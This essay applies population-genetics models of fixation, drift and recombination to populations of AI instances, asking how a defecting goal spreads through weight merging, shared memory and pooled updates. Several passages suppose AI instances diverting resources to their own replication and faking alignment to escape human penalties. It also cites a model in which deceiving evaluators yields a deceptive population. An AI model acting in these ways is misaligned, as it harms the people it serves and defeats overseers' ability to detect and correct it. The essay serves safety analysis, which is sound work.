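# Recombination, model merging and memory sharing among AI instances in models of fixation

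## AI copies as a population, and the three ways they exchange traits

Population genetics studies how a heritable variant spreads through a group of organisms or disappears from it. One of its oldest quantities is the probability of fixation, the chance that a variant that begins in a single individual ends up in every member of the group. Copies of an AI model also multiply, can come to differ from one another, and pass on some of those differences, so researchers have started to apply the same mathematics to them. For AI safety, the variant of interest is a goal that the developers did not intend and only a few copies have.

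In most models of populations of AI copies, each copy inherits from one parent, as a dividing bacterium does. But in real AI systems, developers average the weights of separately trained models, agents read notes that other agents wrote, and a single training run can draw on the work of thousands of copies. *Exchange* is any such transfer of heritable content between lines of descent. It can raise or lower a variant's chance of taking over the population.

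### A changed goal in three copies out of 10,000

OpenAI reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that in September 2026 roughly 10,000 agents, all running on an unreleased internal model, worked at the same time on one open problem in mathematics. In a hypothetical case that is not in OpenAI's account, three of those agents misread an instruction and start pursuing a different aim, such as keeping as much computing time as they can.

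Each of the 10,000 is an *instance*, a running copy of a model with its own context (the text it is currently working from) and possibly its own memory. A *weight set* is one distinct version of a model's parameters, and many instances can run the same one. If all 10,000 share a weight set, the weights cannot explain why three instances differ from the rest, so the changed goal must be in the contexts or memories of those three. If a laboratory had fine-tuned three separate versions of the model, the goal could be in the weights instead.

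Biologists consider a group an evolving population when its members vary, inherit traits and leave unequal numbers of copies. AI instances vary when their goals differ. Inheritance requires a goal to outlast the session, for example because an operator starts new instances from the saved context of an old one. Copying is unequal if instances with a changed goal leave more or fewer successors than the others. Neither the AI nor anyone else has to intend any of this. A *defecting trait* is a heritable disposition that departs from the goal the developers meant the population to keep, so a goal that disappears when the session ends does not qualify.

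Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology formalize this picture in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). They define an instance as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a large deployed model counts as several instances and population size measures compute. A lineage is the set of instances that share a heritable policy, such as those of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year, and an instance's offspring are the instances that its resources support in the next cycle. Design determines how faithfully the policy is inherited, as biology does in organisms.

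For questions about exchange, it is more convenient to use *instance* in its plainer sense of one running copy, since running copies do the reading and writing. *Lineage* can also be used more narrowly, for a line of weight sets or memories in which each inherits from the one before. The distinction between instance and lineage determines the size of the population. Ten thousand instances of one weight set are 10,000 members of a population of contexts and memories, but only one member of a population of weights. For a trait in the weights, the relevant population might be the handful of models that one laboratory maintains, or the models on the public repository Hugging Face, which had passed three million by 2026 according to Gilestro's *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026).

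### Drift, selection and fixation

The standard model of chance and selection in a finite population is the Wright–Fisher model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. In its haploid form, each of N individuals carries one copy of its hereditary material. The next generation also has N individuals, each an identical copy of a parent drawn at random from the current generation, and the same parent can be drawn more than once. Each draw is 1 + s times as likely to pick a given carrier of the variant as a given non-carrier, where s, the *selection coefficient*, is the variant's proportional advantage (positive) or disadvantage (negative) in copying.

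Even with s = 0 the number of carriers wanders from one generation to the next, because some individuals happen to come up twice and others never. This is *drift*. On average it changes nothing, but as *Structural Drift* explains in its account of the process, the sampling variance carries the population toward one of two end states from which it cannot return: nobody has the variant, or everybody has it. The second is *fixation*. For a variant that starts in one individual, the probability of fixation is

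(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

and for a neutral variant it is 1/N, since each of the N individuals is equally likely to be the ancestor of everyone in the distant future.

In a population of N = 10,000, a variant with a copying advantage of 1 per cent (s = 0.01) fixes with a probability of about 0.02, because the numerator is 0.0198 and the denominator is almost exactly 1. A neutral variant fixes with probability 0.0001. With a disadvantage of a tenth of a per cent (s = −0.001), the numerator is about −0.002 and the denominator about −485 million, so the probability is roughly 4 in a trillion. In a population of this size, then, a tiny penalty makes fixation almost impossible, while a trait with a 1 per cent advantage still disappears 98 times out of 100. Most of those losses come early. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the chance that a lone carrier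 with a small advantage leaves no offspring in the first generation at about 37 per cent. The probability of fixation rises in proportion to the number of initial carriers while that number is small. Three instances with a 1 per cent advantage take over with a probability of about 6 per cent, and ten with about 18 per cent.

*Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* notes that the formula is an approximation that holds rigorously only for large N and small s. The numerical error is small. At s = 0.1 in a large population, the formula gives 0.1813, while the exact survival probability for a Poisson-distributed number of offspring is 0.1761. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) traces the simpler rule of thumb, 2s, to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane.

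How copying happens matters much more. In the Moran model, which replaces one individual at a time where Wright–Fisher replaces the whole generation, a favoured variant fixes with probability s, half the Wright–Fisher value. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (2024) shows that replacing an intermediate fraction at each step gives values in between. Larger departures arise when a few individuals leave very many copies. This is surely common in AI, where an operator may discard nearly everything and redeploy one success thousands of times. *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions* (2021) studies this case. For one very heavy-tailed distribution of offspring numbers, the fixation probability is roughly 1/N^(1−s). At N = 10,000 and s = 0.01 this is about 0.00011, compared with 0.02 in the Wright–Fisher model and 0.0001 for a neutral variant. The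 1 per cent advantage has little effect because fixation depends mostly on which individual happens to leave very many copies.

For milder inequality, geneticists keep the formula and replace N in part by the *effective population size*, N_e: the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift as the real one. The fixation probability of a single new variant becomes (1 − e^(−2sN_e/N)) / (1 − e^(−2sN_e)). With 10,000 instances running throughout, it takes these values:

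| Selection coefficient | N_e = 10,000 | N_e = 1,000 | N_e = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| −0.001 | 0.000000000004 | 0.00003 | 0.00009 |

If an operator runs 10,000 instances but seeds each new round from about a hundred of them, the lower right-hand corner applies. The penalised trait is then almost as likely to fix as a neutral one, and about twenty million times more likely to fix than we would calculate using all 10,000 instances.

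The fixation probability also leaves out how long the process takes. In Lo and Zhao's model, which has no drift within a lineage, the expected time for a favoured type to catch up with a rival is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage, divided by its growth advantage. A single carrier with a 1 per cent advantage over 9,999 rivals would need more than 900 generations on average. That is centuries if a generation lasts three months to a year, but days if it lasts the few minutes needed to start a new instance from a saved context.

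### A harmful trait need not be a penalised one

The selection coefficient measures only how a trait affects the number of copies its carriers leave. A defecting trait can be bad for the intended goal without reducing that number, so the table does not show that large populations will remove defecting traits without intervention.

Lo and Zhao illustrate the gap with two behaviours. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed instance spends everything on its own replication. If humans don't respond, the self-directed instance leaves more copies, so selection favours the harmful behaviour. Suppose humans cut the replication of instances they judge to be self-directed by a fraction π, but misjudge one instance in ten. With c = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.1, the growth factor is 0.910 for self-directed instances and 0.891 for compliant ones,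 a selection coefficient of about +0.02. By the Wright–Fisher formula, a single self-directed instance among 10,000 compliant ones would then take over about 4 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 0.3, the factors become 0.730 and 0.873, a coefficient of −0.16, and fixation is effectively impossible. With a penalty of 0.9, self-directed instances that spend a little of their resources on looking aligned outgrow the honest ones, 0.850 to 0.819, because occasional misjudgements now greatly reduce the honest ones' growth. The penalty changes the incentives in each case, but the harm to humans is the same.

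Selection can also favour alignment that lowers an instance's yield in ordinary times. Lo and Zhao assume that instances of one lineage share infrastructure and can fail together, and that humans then prefer to restore the aligned ones. In one case, such failures strike in 5 per cent of generations, serving humans lowers an instance's yield by 10 per cent, humans never misdirect their help and the AI cannot restore itself. The lineage that grows fastest is then one whose instances behave in the aligned way half the time and in a self-directed way the other half.

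In a companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) extend the point to systems that search for their own improvements. They prove that when the evaluator has the wrong target, generating more candidates only moves the system toward the wrong behaviour faster, while the measured score keeps rising. Neutral goals also deserve more worry than they get. As long as a goal changes nothing an operator measures, its selection coefficient *s* is close to zero and its frequency changes by drift alone.

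The fixation formula also assumes, as *From Bad to Good* states, that the carrier's line does not change in any other way before the variant is fixed or lost. This assumption fails when copies exchange traits. A defecting trait can move into a better-performing carrier, or be separated from the traits that made it useful. Favourable variants from different lineages can combine and spread faster together (the Fisher–Muller effect), and selection on one variant can weaken selection on another that is inherited with it (the Hill–Robertson effect). The result depends on how traits are exchanged, and AI systems can do this in three main ways: weight merging, shared memory and pooled updates.

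### Weight merging

Model merging combines the weights of existing models to make a new one. The existing models are usually versions of one base model that different people fine-tuned for different tasks. The survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that merging typically does worse than training one model on all the tasks, but that developers use it when they have the fine-tuned models and cannot get the training data. Developers therefore often merge models without being able to inspect the data that shaped their traits.

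The simplest method is plain averaging, which adds the average of the parents' task vectors to the base model's parameters. A task vector is a parent's parameters minus the base model's. If only one of ten parents carries a change, the child receives it at a tenth of its size. It is harder to say how much of the resulting behaviour survives because, as Gilestro points out, a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. A tenth of the change might produce a weak version of the behaviour or none of it.

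Averaging works poorly when parents have changed the same parameter in opposite directions. *TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a remedy that also changes the form of inheritance. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes the steps. The method first sets the small entries of each task vector to zero. For each parameter, it then sums the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. It averages only the changes with that sign, scales the result and adds it to the base model.

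Suppose three parents changed a parameter by +0.5, −0.1 and −0.2, and all three changes survive trimming. The plain average is +0.07. Under TIES, the sum is +0.2, so only the positive change is kept, and the merged model inherits the full +0.5, before scaling. If the changes had been +0.2, −0.3 and −0.3, the first parent's change would have been discarded. Inheritance of a single parameter under TIES is therefore close to all-or-nothing, and it depends more on the size of a change than on how many parents share it. One parent with a strong disposition can override two with weak ones. However, a disposition usually involves many parameters, so it can be inherited at some and lost at others, and a disposition that consists of many small changes may not survive trimming.

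Many developers train only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen base model. Adapters are easy to copy, swap and average, but averaging dilutes them just as it dilutes full task vectors. LoRA-LEGO, a method in the *Efficient Task Adaptation* survey, splits adapters into components, groups similar components from different adapters, and builds the merged adapter from the centre of each group.

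Another way to combine adapters is to keep them whole and use a router, a small trained component that selects the adapter suited to each task or input. Some routers mix several adapters. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) includes routing among its families of merging methods, but routing passes on traits differently from blending. A defecting trait in one adapter enters the combined system undiluted and appears only on inputs routed to that adapter, so tests on other inputs will miss it.

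In all these variants, the offspring are the new weight set and every instance later run from it. Merging leaves the parents unchanged, so it adds a member to the population, and the trait becomes more or less common only when operators decide which weight sets to keep running.

### Shared memory

When instances share memory, their weights do not change. One instance writes text, such as a note in a shared file, a message to its group or a lesson at the end of a task. Another instance later retrieves the text into its context, where it affects what that instance does. If the second instance writes down its own version, the content has gone through another generation.

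OpenAI's mathematical effort relied on this channel both within and between groups of agents. Agents could send messages within their own group, and those working on the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million. OpenAI also used its coding agent Codex to pick out each group's most useful insights and give them to the other groups as new prompts. Messages within a group passed content on verbatim, while content shared between groups was first filtered for usefulness and summarized. If one of our three imaginary agents had written a changed goal into a message, that goal could have reached the rest of its group intact, but it would have reached other groups only if it looked like an insight or was attached to one.

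The text of a note reaches the reader whole, but the *goal* in it may not be passed on, since the reader may disregard the note or never retrieve it, and the next editor of the file can delete it. Inheritance through memory is therefore easier to reverse than a change of weights. It is also fast. A parent in the Wright–Fisher model with a 1 per cent advantage leaves 1.01 offspring on average, but a single entry in a popular file can have thousands of readers within the hour. This is another case of the jackpot pattern, in which a note's location can matter more than any advantage its content gives the reader.

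Lo and Zhao model Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during their lifetimes. They find that a population relying on natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long to adapt when the best-suited behaviour starts out rare. When individuals also pass on learned improvements, the time to adapt no longer depends on how rare that behaviour was at first. Learners in the model pass improvements only to their own descendants. A shared memory also passes lessons between AI instances that are not descended from each other, and it spreads bad lessons as readily as good ones.

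### Pooled updates

In a pooled update, many instances contribute to a change in one shared set of weights. The developer collects either a proposed weight adjustment or a transcript of its work from each instance. A central process combines these contributions and updates the weights, and the developer then moves all instances to the new version. OpenAI carried out that last step in the middle of its agents' project, when it switched them to a newly available, further-trained version of the internal model. OpenAI does not say whether the agents' own work was used in the further training.

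When the central process averages adjustments from 10,000 instances, each instance supplies 0.01 per cent of the total, and our three agents with the changed goal together supply 0.03 per cent. This is the same dilution as in plain weight averaging, but with far more parents.

Transcripts behave differently, because each one is either included in the training set or left out. Gilestro shows that, in the simplest case, fitting a model to samples of its predecessor's output is exactly a Wright–Fisher process in which the samples are the individuals. N is then the size of the training set, however many instances are running. If the developer draws 1,000 transcripts at random from a pool of 10,000, three of which show the changed goal, the chance that none of the three is drawn is roughly 73 per cent. If one is drawn, the new model is trained to imitate the whole transcript, and the effect on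 its weights depends on how strongly the training responds to a single example.

Either way, all instances inherit the pooled traits at once. In the Wright–Fisher model, a new variant has to survive a long period of rarity, during which chance usually eliminates it. A trait that gets through the pooling step skips this period because every instance switches to weights that contain it, leaving no unchanged instances to outcompete the carriers.

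## Theory of linked variants: how exchange changes one trait's chance of fixation

The Wright–Fisher formula describes one variant in a population whose members are otherwise alike. Real copies differ in many ways at once. An agent whose goal has changed may also have found a better method of proof and written down a false lemma. An operator who starts new instances from its saved context copies all three. *Linkage* is the tendency of variants in the same carrier to pass to the next generation together. Without exchange, linkage is complete, and a variant can spread only through the descendants of the copy in which it arose. Its chance of fixation therefore depends heavily on what else that copy carries. Exchange allows the variant to move to other carriers without the rest of what that copy carries.

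### Competition between favourable variants

Suppose three favourable variants, A, B and C, arise at about the same time in three different lineages. Without exchange, the lineages compete and only one can take over the population. Geneticists call this competition *clonal interference*. If the lineage with A wins, B and C disappear. B then has to arise again in a copy that already carries A, and C in a copy that already carries both. With exchange, a carrier of A and a carrier of B can produce a copy with both, and all three variants can fix in about the time one would need alone. This gain in speed is the Fisher–Muller effect, named after the geneticists Hermann Muller, who drew this case in 1932, and Ronald Fisher, who made a similar argument in 1930.

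Whether favourable variants interfere with each other's spread depends on how often they arise. Joachim Krug's *Dynamics of adaptation in asexual and sexual populations* derives a rough condition. If favourable variants arise at rate U per copy per generation, a population of N copies produces NU of them each generation. A fraction of about 2s, where s is the selection coefficient, survives early loss to chance, leaving about 2sNU per generation. Each survivor takes about ln(N)/s generations to spread, so about 2NU ln(N) rivals that survive early loss appear in that time. The selection coefficient cancels because a stronger variant is more likely to survive but also spreads faster.

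If that number is far below one, each variant fixes before the next starts to spread, and exchange has nothing to combine. If it is far above one, interference is unavoidable. Geneticists also write the condition as NU ln(Ns) > 1, since a variant grows steadily only once it has about 1/s carriers. For N = 10,000 and s = 0.01, this puts the threshold at one favourable variant in 46,000 copyings, and Krug's version at one in 184,000, so both figures are approximate. For comparison, Neher (2013), in *Genetic Draft, Selective Interference, and Population Genetics of Rapid Adaptation*, cites an estimate of about one in 100,000 for the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, with an average advantage of about 1 per cent. The rate for AI agents is unknown, but agents that record a lesson after every task probably produce useful variants much more often than bacteria do.

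Crow and Kimura (1965), in *Evolution in Sexual and Asexual Populations*, calculated how much speed exchange adds. They asked how many generations, g, pass before the descendants of one favourable variant produce another. Without exchange, the population incorporates one favourable variant every g generations. With free exchange it can incorporate all NUg variants that arise in that time, so the ratio of the two speeds is NUg, where

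g = (1/s) ln[N(e^(s/(NU)) − 1) + 1].

With s = 0.01 and one favourable variant per 100 million copyings, exchange makes practically no difference in a population of 1,000. The ratio is 2.15 in a population of 100,000 and 1,380 in a population of 100 million. U and s affect the result only through U/s, so exchange adds most when a large population makes many small improvements. Crow and Kimura warn that their largest ratios are not realistic because other factors would limit the speed first.

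Another reason the ratios are probably too high is that Crow and Kimura leave out early losses to chance, reasoning that these are about the same with and without exchange. But these losses also reduce the number of competing variants. In a population of 10,000 with s = 0.01 and one favourable variant per million copyings, the formula gives a ratio of 9.75. Only about 2 in 100 such variants escape early loss, and if U counts only those, the ratio falls to about 1.2. With one favourable variant per 10,000 copyings, it falls from 462 to about 17. That is still a large effect, and it is close to the 18 competing variants that Krug's expression predicts for the same case.

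Interference also changes which variants fix. In Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski's 1998 theory, a variant fixes only if no better one appears while it is spreading, so fewer variants fix and those that do have larger effects. The theory works when a few variants are much better than the rest. When most variants have effects of similar size, as Neher explains, a lineage wins by accumulating several of them, and a new variant has much chance only if it arises in a copy that is already among the fittest. A defecting trait with a 1 per cent advantage would usually arise in an average copy. In a population that is improving quickly and exchanges nothing, the trait would then disappear with its carriers despite its advantage.

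Neher, Shraiman and Fisher (2010), in *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations*, calculated how much exchange is needed to rescue such variants. If each individual exchanges with probability r per generation, interference matters little once r exceeds 2s√(NU). With 10,000 copies (N), s = 0.01 and one favourable variant per hundred copyings (U = 0.01), the threshold is r = 0.2, or one exchange every five generations. Far below this threshold, the speed of adaptation increases only with the logarithm of NU and is proportional to the square of r, so halving r cuts the speed to a quarter.

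They obtained this pattern with three mechanisms of exchange. In the first, two parents distribute their variants at random between two offspring. In the second, a newcomer draws its variants from the whole population, somewhat as an agent might assemble its working notes from a shared archive. In the third, an individual copies a single variant from a partner, as an agent does when it copies one note from another agent. The results agree closely enough to suggest that the mechanism matters less than the rate of exchange. However, all three mechanisms pass variants on whole, so these results do not cover merging models by averaging their weights.

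### Linked selection as extra drift

In 1966 William Hill and Alan Robertson simulated two linked variants in a finite population and found that selection on one lowered the other's chance of fixation, even though neither affected how useful the other was. Suppose that, in a population of agents that differ in many skills, one agent acquires a changed goal that gives it a 1 per cent advantage in copying. The number of copies its descendants leave will depend mostly on their other traits, which have nothing to do with the goal. These differences make the goal's frequency fluctuate more at random, as it would in a smaller population, where drift is stronger. Geneticists call this weakening of selection by selection on linked variants the Hill–Robertson effect, and commonly describe it as a fall in the effective population size, N_e.

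Felsenstein's *The Evolutionary Advantage of Recombination* (1974) showed that Hill and Robertson's argument is the Fisher–Muller argument in another form. Fisher and Muller considered how fast the whole population improves, while Hill and Robertson considered a single variant's chance of fixation, which is what matters for a defecting trait.

Suppose 10,000 agents exchange so little that linked selection reduces N_e to 1,000. The fixation formula then gives a favoured trait with s = 0.01 a chance of about 0.002 of taking over, down from about 0.02. The chance for a penalised trait with s = −0.001 rises from about 4 in a trillion to 3 in 100,000.

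The chance of three in 100,000 applies to each new variant separately, so if penalised traits of this kind keep arising, about one in 32,000 of them will fix. With the full effective size of 10,000, about one in 240 billion would.

The calculation with N_e reduced tenfold to 1,000 gets the direction of the effect right and gives some idea of its size, but its numbers are not predictions, because no single value of N_e describes linked selection correctly. In ordinary drift, a carrier's luck in one generation doesn't affect its luck in the next. A trait in a superior agent, however, keeps benefiting from the agent's other traits for as long as they stay together. Neher calls the resulting changes in frequency genetic draft, a term from the geneticist John Gillespie, and argues that rescaling the population size hides how different they are from drift. In a large population, ordinary drift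 may be negligible while harmful variants still reach high frequencies because they are linked to good ones.

### Hitchhiking, accumulated faults and the rare clean copy

*Hitchhiking* is the spread of a neutral or harmful variant because it is linked to a favoured one. Suppose the penalised goal (s = −0.001) arises in an agent that has just discovered a method that gives a 1 per cent advantage, so that their combined advantage is about 0.9 per cent. If other differences between agents are small enough to ignore, the pair has a probability of about 0.018 of taking over a population of 10,000, compared with 4 in a trillion for the goal alone.

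Crow and Kimura show that if exchange separates two linked variants with probability r per generation, they stay together for 1/r generations on average. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage needs roughly 920 generations to spread through 10,000 copies. If r is one in a thousand, about 40 per cent of its lines of descent will still have the original pairing by then, compared with only about one in 10,000 if r is one in a hundred.

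For agents that share text, r depends on how they share it. Starting new instances from a complete saved context keeps everything together, so r is zero. OpenAI's practice of selecting single insights from one group of agents and giving them to the others would have made r high, unless the insight's wording included the changed goal.

Separation creates copies that have the method without the goal, and selection can then gradually favour these over copies that have both. If the goal carries a disadvantage of 0.1 per cent, selection needs about 9,000 generations to reduce it from 99 per cent of copies to 1 per cent. That takes weeks if a generation lasts a few minutes, but millennia if a generation is a training cycle of several months, and the developers will have replaced the whole system long before then.

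Harmful variants can also accumulate without being linked to a favoured one. Muller pointed out in 1964 that a population without exchange can never have fewer harmful variants in any line than its best line has now. *The Ratchet and the Red Queen* recounts that Felsenstein named this idea *Muller's ratchet* ten years later. The copies with the fewest harmful variants are often a small group, and eventually, by chance, none of them leaves descendants. Only a chance repair could then recreate their type. The next-best group becomes the best and is eventually lost in the same way. With exchange, two copies with different harmful variants can produce one that has neither.

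The size of the fault-free group depends on how often faults (harmful variants) arise and how much each one reduces copying. If every new copy acquires U new faults on average and each fault reduces copying by a proportion s_d, the fault-free share settles at e^(−U/s_d). With U = 0.1 and s_d = 0.02, that share is e^(−5), or 0.7 per cent, and the average copy has five faults. A population of 10,000 would then contain about 67 fault-free copies, enough to persist for some time, while a population of 500 would contain three or four, which could easily vanish within a few generations.

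The ratchet is less of a threat to AI systems than to microbes because developers keep old versions. A laboratory can restore a clean weight set or memory file that it has archived, but it won't know which versions are free of a defecting trait if no test detects that trait.

Peck (1994), in *A Ruby in the Rubbish*, examined how a constant supply of faults affects a single favourable variant. In his model of a very large population, the faults have little effect on the variant's fate if reproduction is sexual, but they can make its loss much more likely if most offspring have only one parent. A variant that raises fitness by 1 per cent cannot make up for even one fault that lowers it by 2 per cent. Without exchange, it can therefore survive in the long run only if it arises in a copy with no faults. In the example, that reduces its chance of fixation from about 0.02 to 0.7 per cent of 0.02,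 or 0.00013, which is hardly better than a neutral variant's chance in a population of 10,000. The restriction does not fully apply to variants whose advantage exceeds the harm done by a fault.

If the favourable variant is a defecting trait, the faults protect the population from it. Among isolated agents whose notes contain many small errors, a changed goal with a slight copying advantage would nearly always be stuck in an agent that is being outcompeted for other reasons. If the agents could read each other's notes, the goal could pass to an agent that is doing well.

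### Favoured traits gain from exchange and penalised traits lose

Clonal interference, the Hill–Robertson effect, hitchhiking and Peck's result all involve the same weakness. Without exchange, a trait's success depends largely on its companions. With exchange, it depends more on the trait's own selection coefficient, so selection becomes more effective. A defecting trait that selection favours becomes more likely to take over, and one that selection penalises becomes less likely to do so. With the effective sizes used above, the chances for a single new trait among 10,000 copies are:

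| Defecting trait | Little exchange (N_e = 1,000) | Free exchange (N_e = 10,000) | Effect of exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured (s = +0.01) | 0.002 | 0.02 | 10 times more likely to fix |
| Neutral (s = 0) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | none |
| Penalised (s = −0.001) | 0.00003 | 0.000000000004 | about 7.6 million times less likely to fix |

There is therefore no general answer to whether it is safe to let agents share what they learn. In Lo and Zhao's example of humans who penalise self-directed behaviour, self-directed instances had an advantage of about 2 per cent under a weak penalty and a disadvantage of 16 per cent under a stronger one. Exchange would make a takeover more likely under the weak penalty and less likely under the stronger one.

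The ratios in the last column could mislead a developer who doesn't know which traits selection favours. Exchange reduces the penalised trait's chance of fixation by a factor of millions, but that chance was only 3 in 100,000 without exchange, so the reduction prevents few takeovers. Exchange also raises the favoured trait's chance by nearly 2 percentage points. On these numbers, it increases the total number of defecting traits that reach fixation unless penalised traits arise at least about 570 times as often as favoured ones. More damaging traits might change this result if their companions could carry them to fixation, but mild selection against most defecting traits is not enough to show that free exchange is safe.

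The neutral row can also mislead, because exchange changes how a neutral trait fixes even though it leaves the overall chance at 1/N. The chance stays the same because the trait is as likely to arise in a promising carrier as in a poor one. With free exchange, the trait has to drift to fixation, which takes on the order of N generations. Without exchange, it can reach every copy much faster if it happens to be in a lineage that is taking over for other reasons, and the developers then have much less time to notice.

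These results assume that exchange is unbiased, so that a trait is no more likely to enter a new carrier than to be left behind, and that each variant has the same effect regardless of which other variants accompany it. Traits that promote their own transfer, and traits that work only as a combination of several parts, behave differently.

### Maynard Smith's objection

In 1968 the biologist John Maynard Smith objected that the Fisher–Muller argument does not hold in an infinitely large population. If variants A and B each occur in 1 per cent of copies, independently of one another, then one copy in 10,000 has both. Exchange between a copy with only A and a copy with only B can produce a copy with both, but exchange between a copy with both and a copy with neither can separate A from B. In these proportions the two events are equally frequent, so exchange does not change the share of copies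 that have both.

Geneticists measure the imbalance with the quantity

D = (share with both) × (share with neither) − (share with only A) × (share with only B).

If exchange separates the variants at rate r, it changes the share with both by −rD per generation. In the example, D = 0.0001 × 0.9801 − 0.0099 × 0.0099 = 0. If A and B each multiply a carrier's number of offspring by a fixed factor, selection increases both products in the same proportion, so D stays at zero and exchange never has any effect.

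But real populations are finite. Felsenstein reviewed the dispute and found that exchange had an advantage in the models with finite populations but not in those with infinite ones. If A and B each occur in ten of 10,000 copies, the expected number of copies with both is 0.01. There are almost always none, so D is negative, and exchange can create the combination but has no existing ones to destroy.

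Selection tends to preserve this shortage. A population that contains the combination of A and B early will fix it quickly, and then neither variant is still spreading. In a population that lacks the combination, carriers of A and carriers of B slow each other's spread for a long time. So at any given time, favourable variants that are still spreading tend to be in different carriers. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* attributes the gain in speed from recombination to breaking up such negative associations.

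The reply works only if new variants are rare enough. Eshel and Feldman (1970), in *On the Evolutionary Effect of Recombination*, drew attention to Crow and Kimura's assumption that the mutation rate is very small even though the population is large. That assumption is doubtful for AI copies. Instances that run the same weights on similar prompts are likely to make the same mistake, so one variant could arise independently hundreds or thousands of times. If 3,000 of 10,000 agents misread an instruction and, independently, 3,000 find a better method, about 900 will have both from the start. Exchange would then add little, as in Maynard Smith's infinite population. His objection is therefore strongest for errors that a model makes often, and weak for a rare accident that changes the goals of three agents in 10,000.

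### Copies that are almost identical

Exchange also has no effect between identical copies, since averaging two identical weight sets returns the same weights. When only a few copies differ, most exchanges still change nothing, because most pairs are still identical. If ten copies in 10,000 have only A and ten others have only B, the chance that a random pair contains one of each is 2 in a million. Even with 10,000 random exchanges per generation, such a pair would meet only about once in 50 generations.

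Selection further reduces the benefit of exchange because it fills the population with descendants of whichever copy did best recently. Pearce and Fisher (2019), in *Rapid adaptation in large populations with very rare sex*, note that close relatives gain little by mating with each other. The benefit of exchange therefore depends on how the population produces and maintains differences among its copies in the time between exchanges.

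In one model, each individual has two chromosomes that accumulate favourable mutations of equal size, and occasional matings swap whole chromosomes without mixing their contents. An agent made up of a weight set and a separate memory file would have roughly this structure if operators sometimes paired one agent's weights with another's memory. When swaps are rare, the speed of adaptation depends on log(Nr)/log(N), where N is the population size and r is the rate of mating. With 10,000 individuals that each mate once in 1,000 generations, this ratio is 0.25. With a million individuals and the same r, it is 0.5. Very rare exchange therefore has more influence in larger populations. If Nr is below one, there are typically no matings in a given generation, and mating has a negligible effect.

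The population alternates between two phases. In the first, new mutations produce the fittest individuals, and genetic differences build up. In the second, matings produce the fittest individuals by combining the best chromosomes, so mean fitness jumps and most of the differences disappear. A defecting trait that happens to be on one of those chromosomes would spread with it during the jump.

The total gain is limited, however. As r becomes much larger than s, the two chromosomes evolve independently, and the speed approaches twice that of a single chromosome. Even without mating, an individual with both chromosomes adapts slightly faster than a single chromosome. Swapping two intact blocks therefore less than doubles the speed, however often it happens. The ratios in the hundreds that Crow and Kimura calculated require exchange that can separate almost any variant from any other. Agents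 that copy individual notes come closer to such exchange than operators who swap whole memory files.

The theory hardly applies to merging weights among 10,000 instances of one weight set, because their weights are identical. It applies to their contexts and memories to the extent that these have diverged. If a laboratory starts every round from one agent's memory, it removes most of the differences that exchange could act on, but every copy then inherits any defecting trait in that memory.

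### Variants that an AI designs

In the genetic models, new variants arise at random. Useful ones are rare and arise separately, so combining them is very valuable. An AI system that rewrites its own instructions or designs its successor may instead aim for improvements and include several in one step.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with a directed tree of possible programs. Each program designs descendants with certain probabilities, and humans determine its fitness by deciding how much computing power to give those descendants. Because the tree only branches outwards, evolution can never return to an earlier program. The model therefore need not settle into a stable mixture of types, as genetic models with reversible mutations do. Without further assumptions, fitness can even decline towards zero.

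A trait's success in this model depends on its *lineage exponent*, which measures the long-run growth of a program's line of descendants. It is the geometric mean, across generations, of the descendants' average fitness in each generation. A program can therefore do badly at first and still win. Suppose one line keeps a fitness of 1, while a rival has a fitness of 0.9 in the first generation and 1.02 in every later one. The rival is ahead from the seventh generation on. Under the Wright–Fisher formula, it would count as a penalised variant with s = −0.1 and have almost no chance of fixation. If a defecting trait also makes its carriers better at designing successors, its current selection coefficient is a poor guide to its long-run success.

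Harris proves that fitness concentrates on the highest reachable value if fitness is bounded and every AI has some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. If deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness beyond what its real ability earns, the population ends up both capable and deceptive.

Harris states that the model does not include communication between AIs, so it is of little use for studying exchange. Every program has exactly one parent and cannot take anything from a rival branch. The model also tracks each program's share of the population without chance losses, so the random associations between variants that make exchange useful in finite populations cannot arise. The tree describes what happens to a defecting trait when copies are isolated and inventive, and adding exchange would require a different model.

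A designer that could read other branches could deliberately put A and B into one successor without waiting for their carriers to meet, which would largely remove the delay behind the Fisher–Muller effect. It could also repair known faults, which would stop the ratchet. Hitchhiking would still be possible, because a designer that copies a successful component also copies anything in it that the designer has not noticed.

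Lo and Zhao compare how quickly three kinds of population adapt. Darwinian populations rely on selection among fixed behaviours. Lamarckian populations also inherit what individuals learn. Agent-directed populations generate several variants of each individual, evaluate them and keep the best for further learning. Lo and Zhao measure how far a population is from the best behaviour by the growth it loses in each generation. For example, if one action succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the alternative 20 per cent, a population grows fastest when 80 per cent of its members choose the first. A population that splits evenly grows about 18 per cent less per generation. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed adaptation eliminates this loss fastest, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian adaptation.

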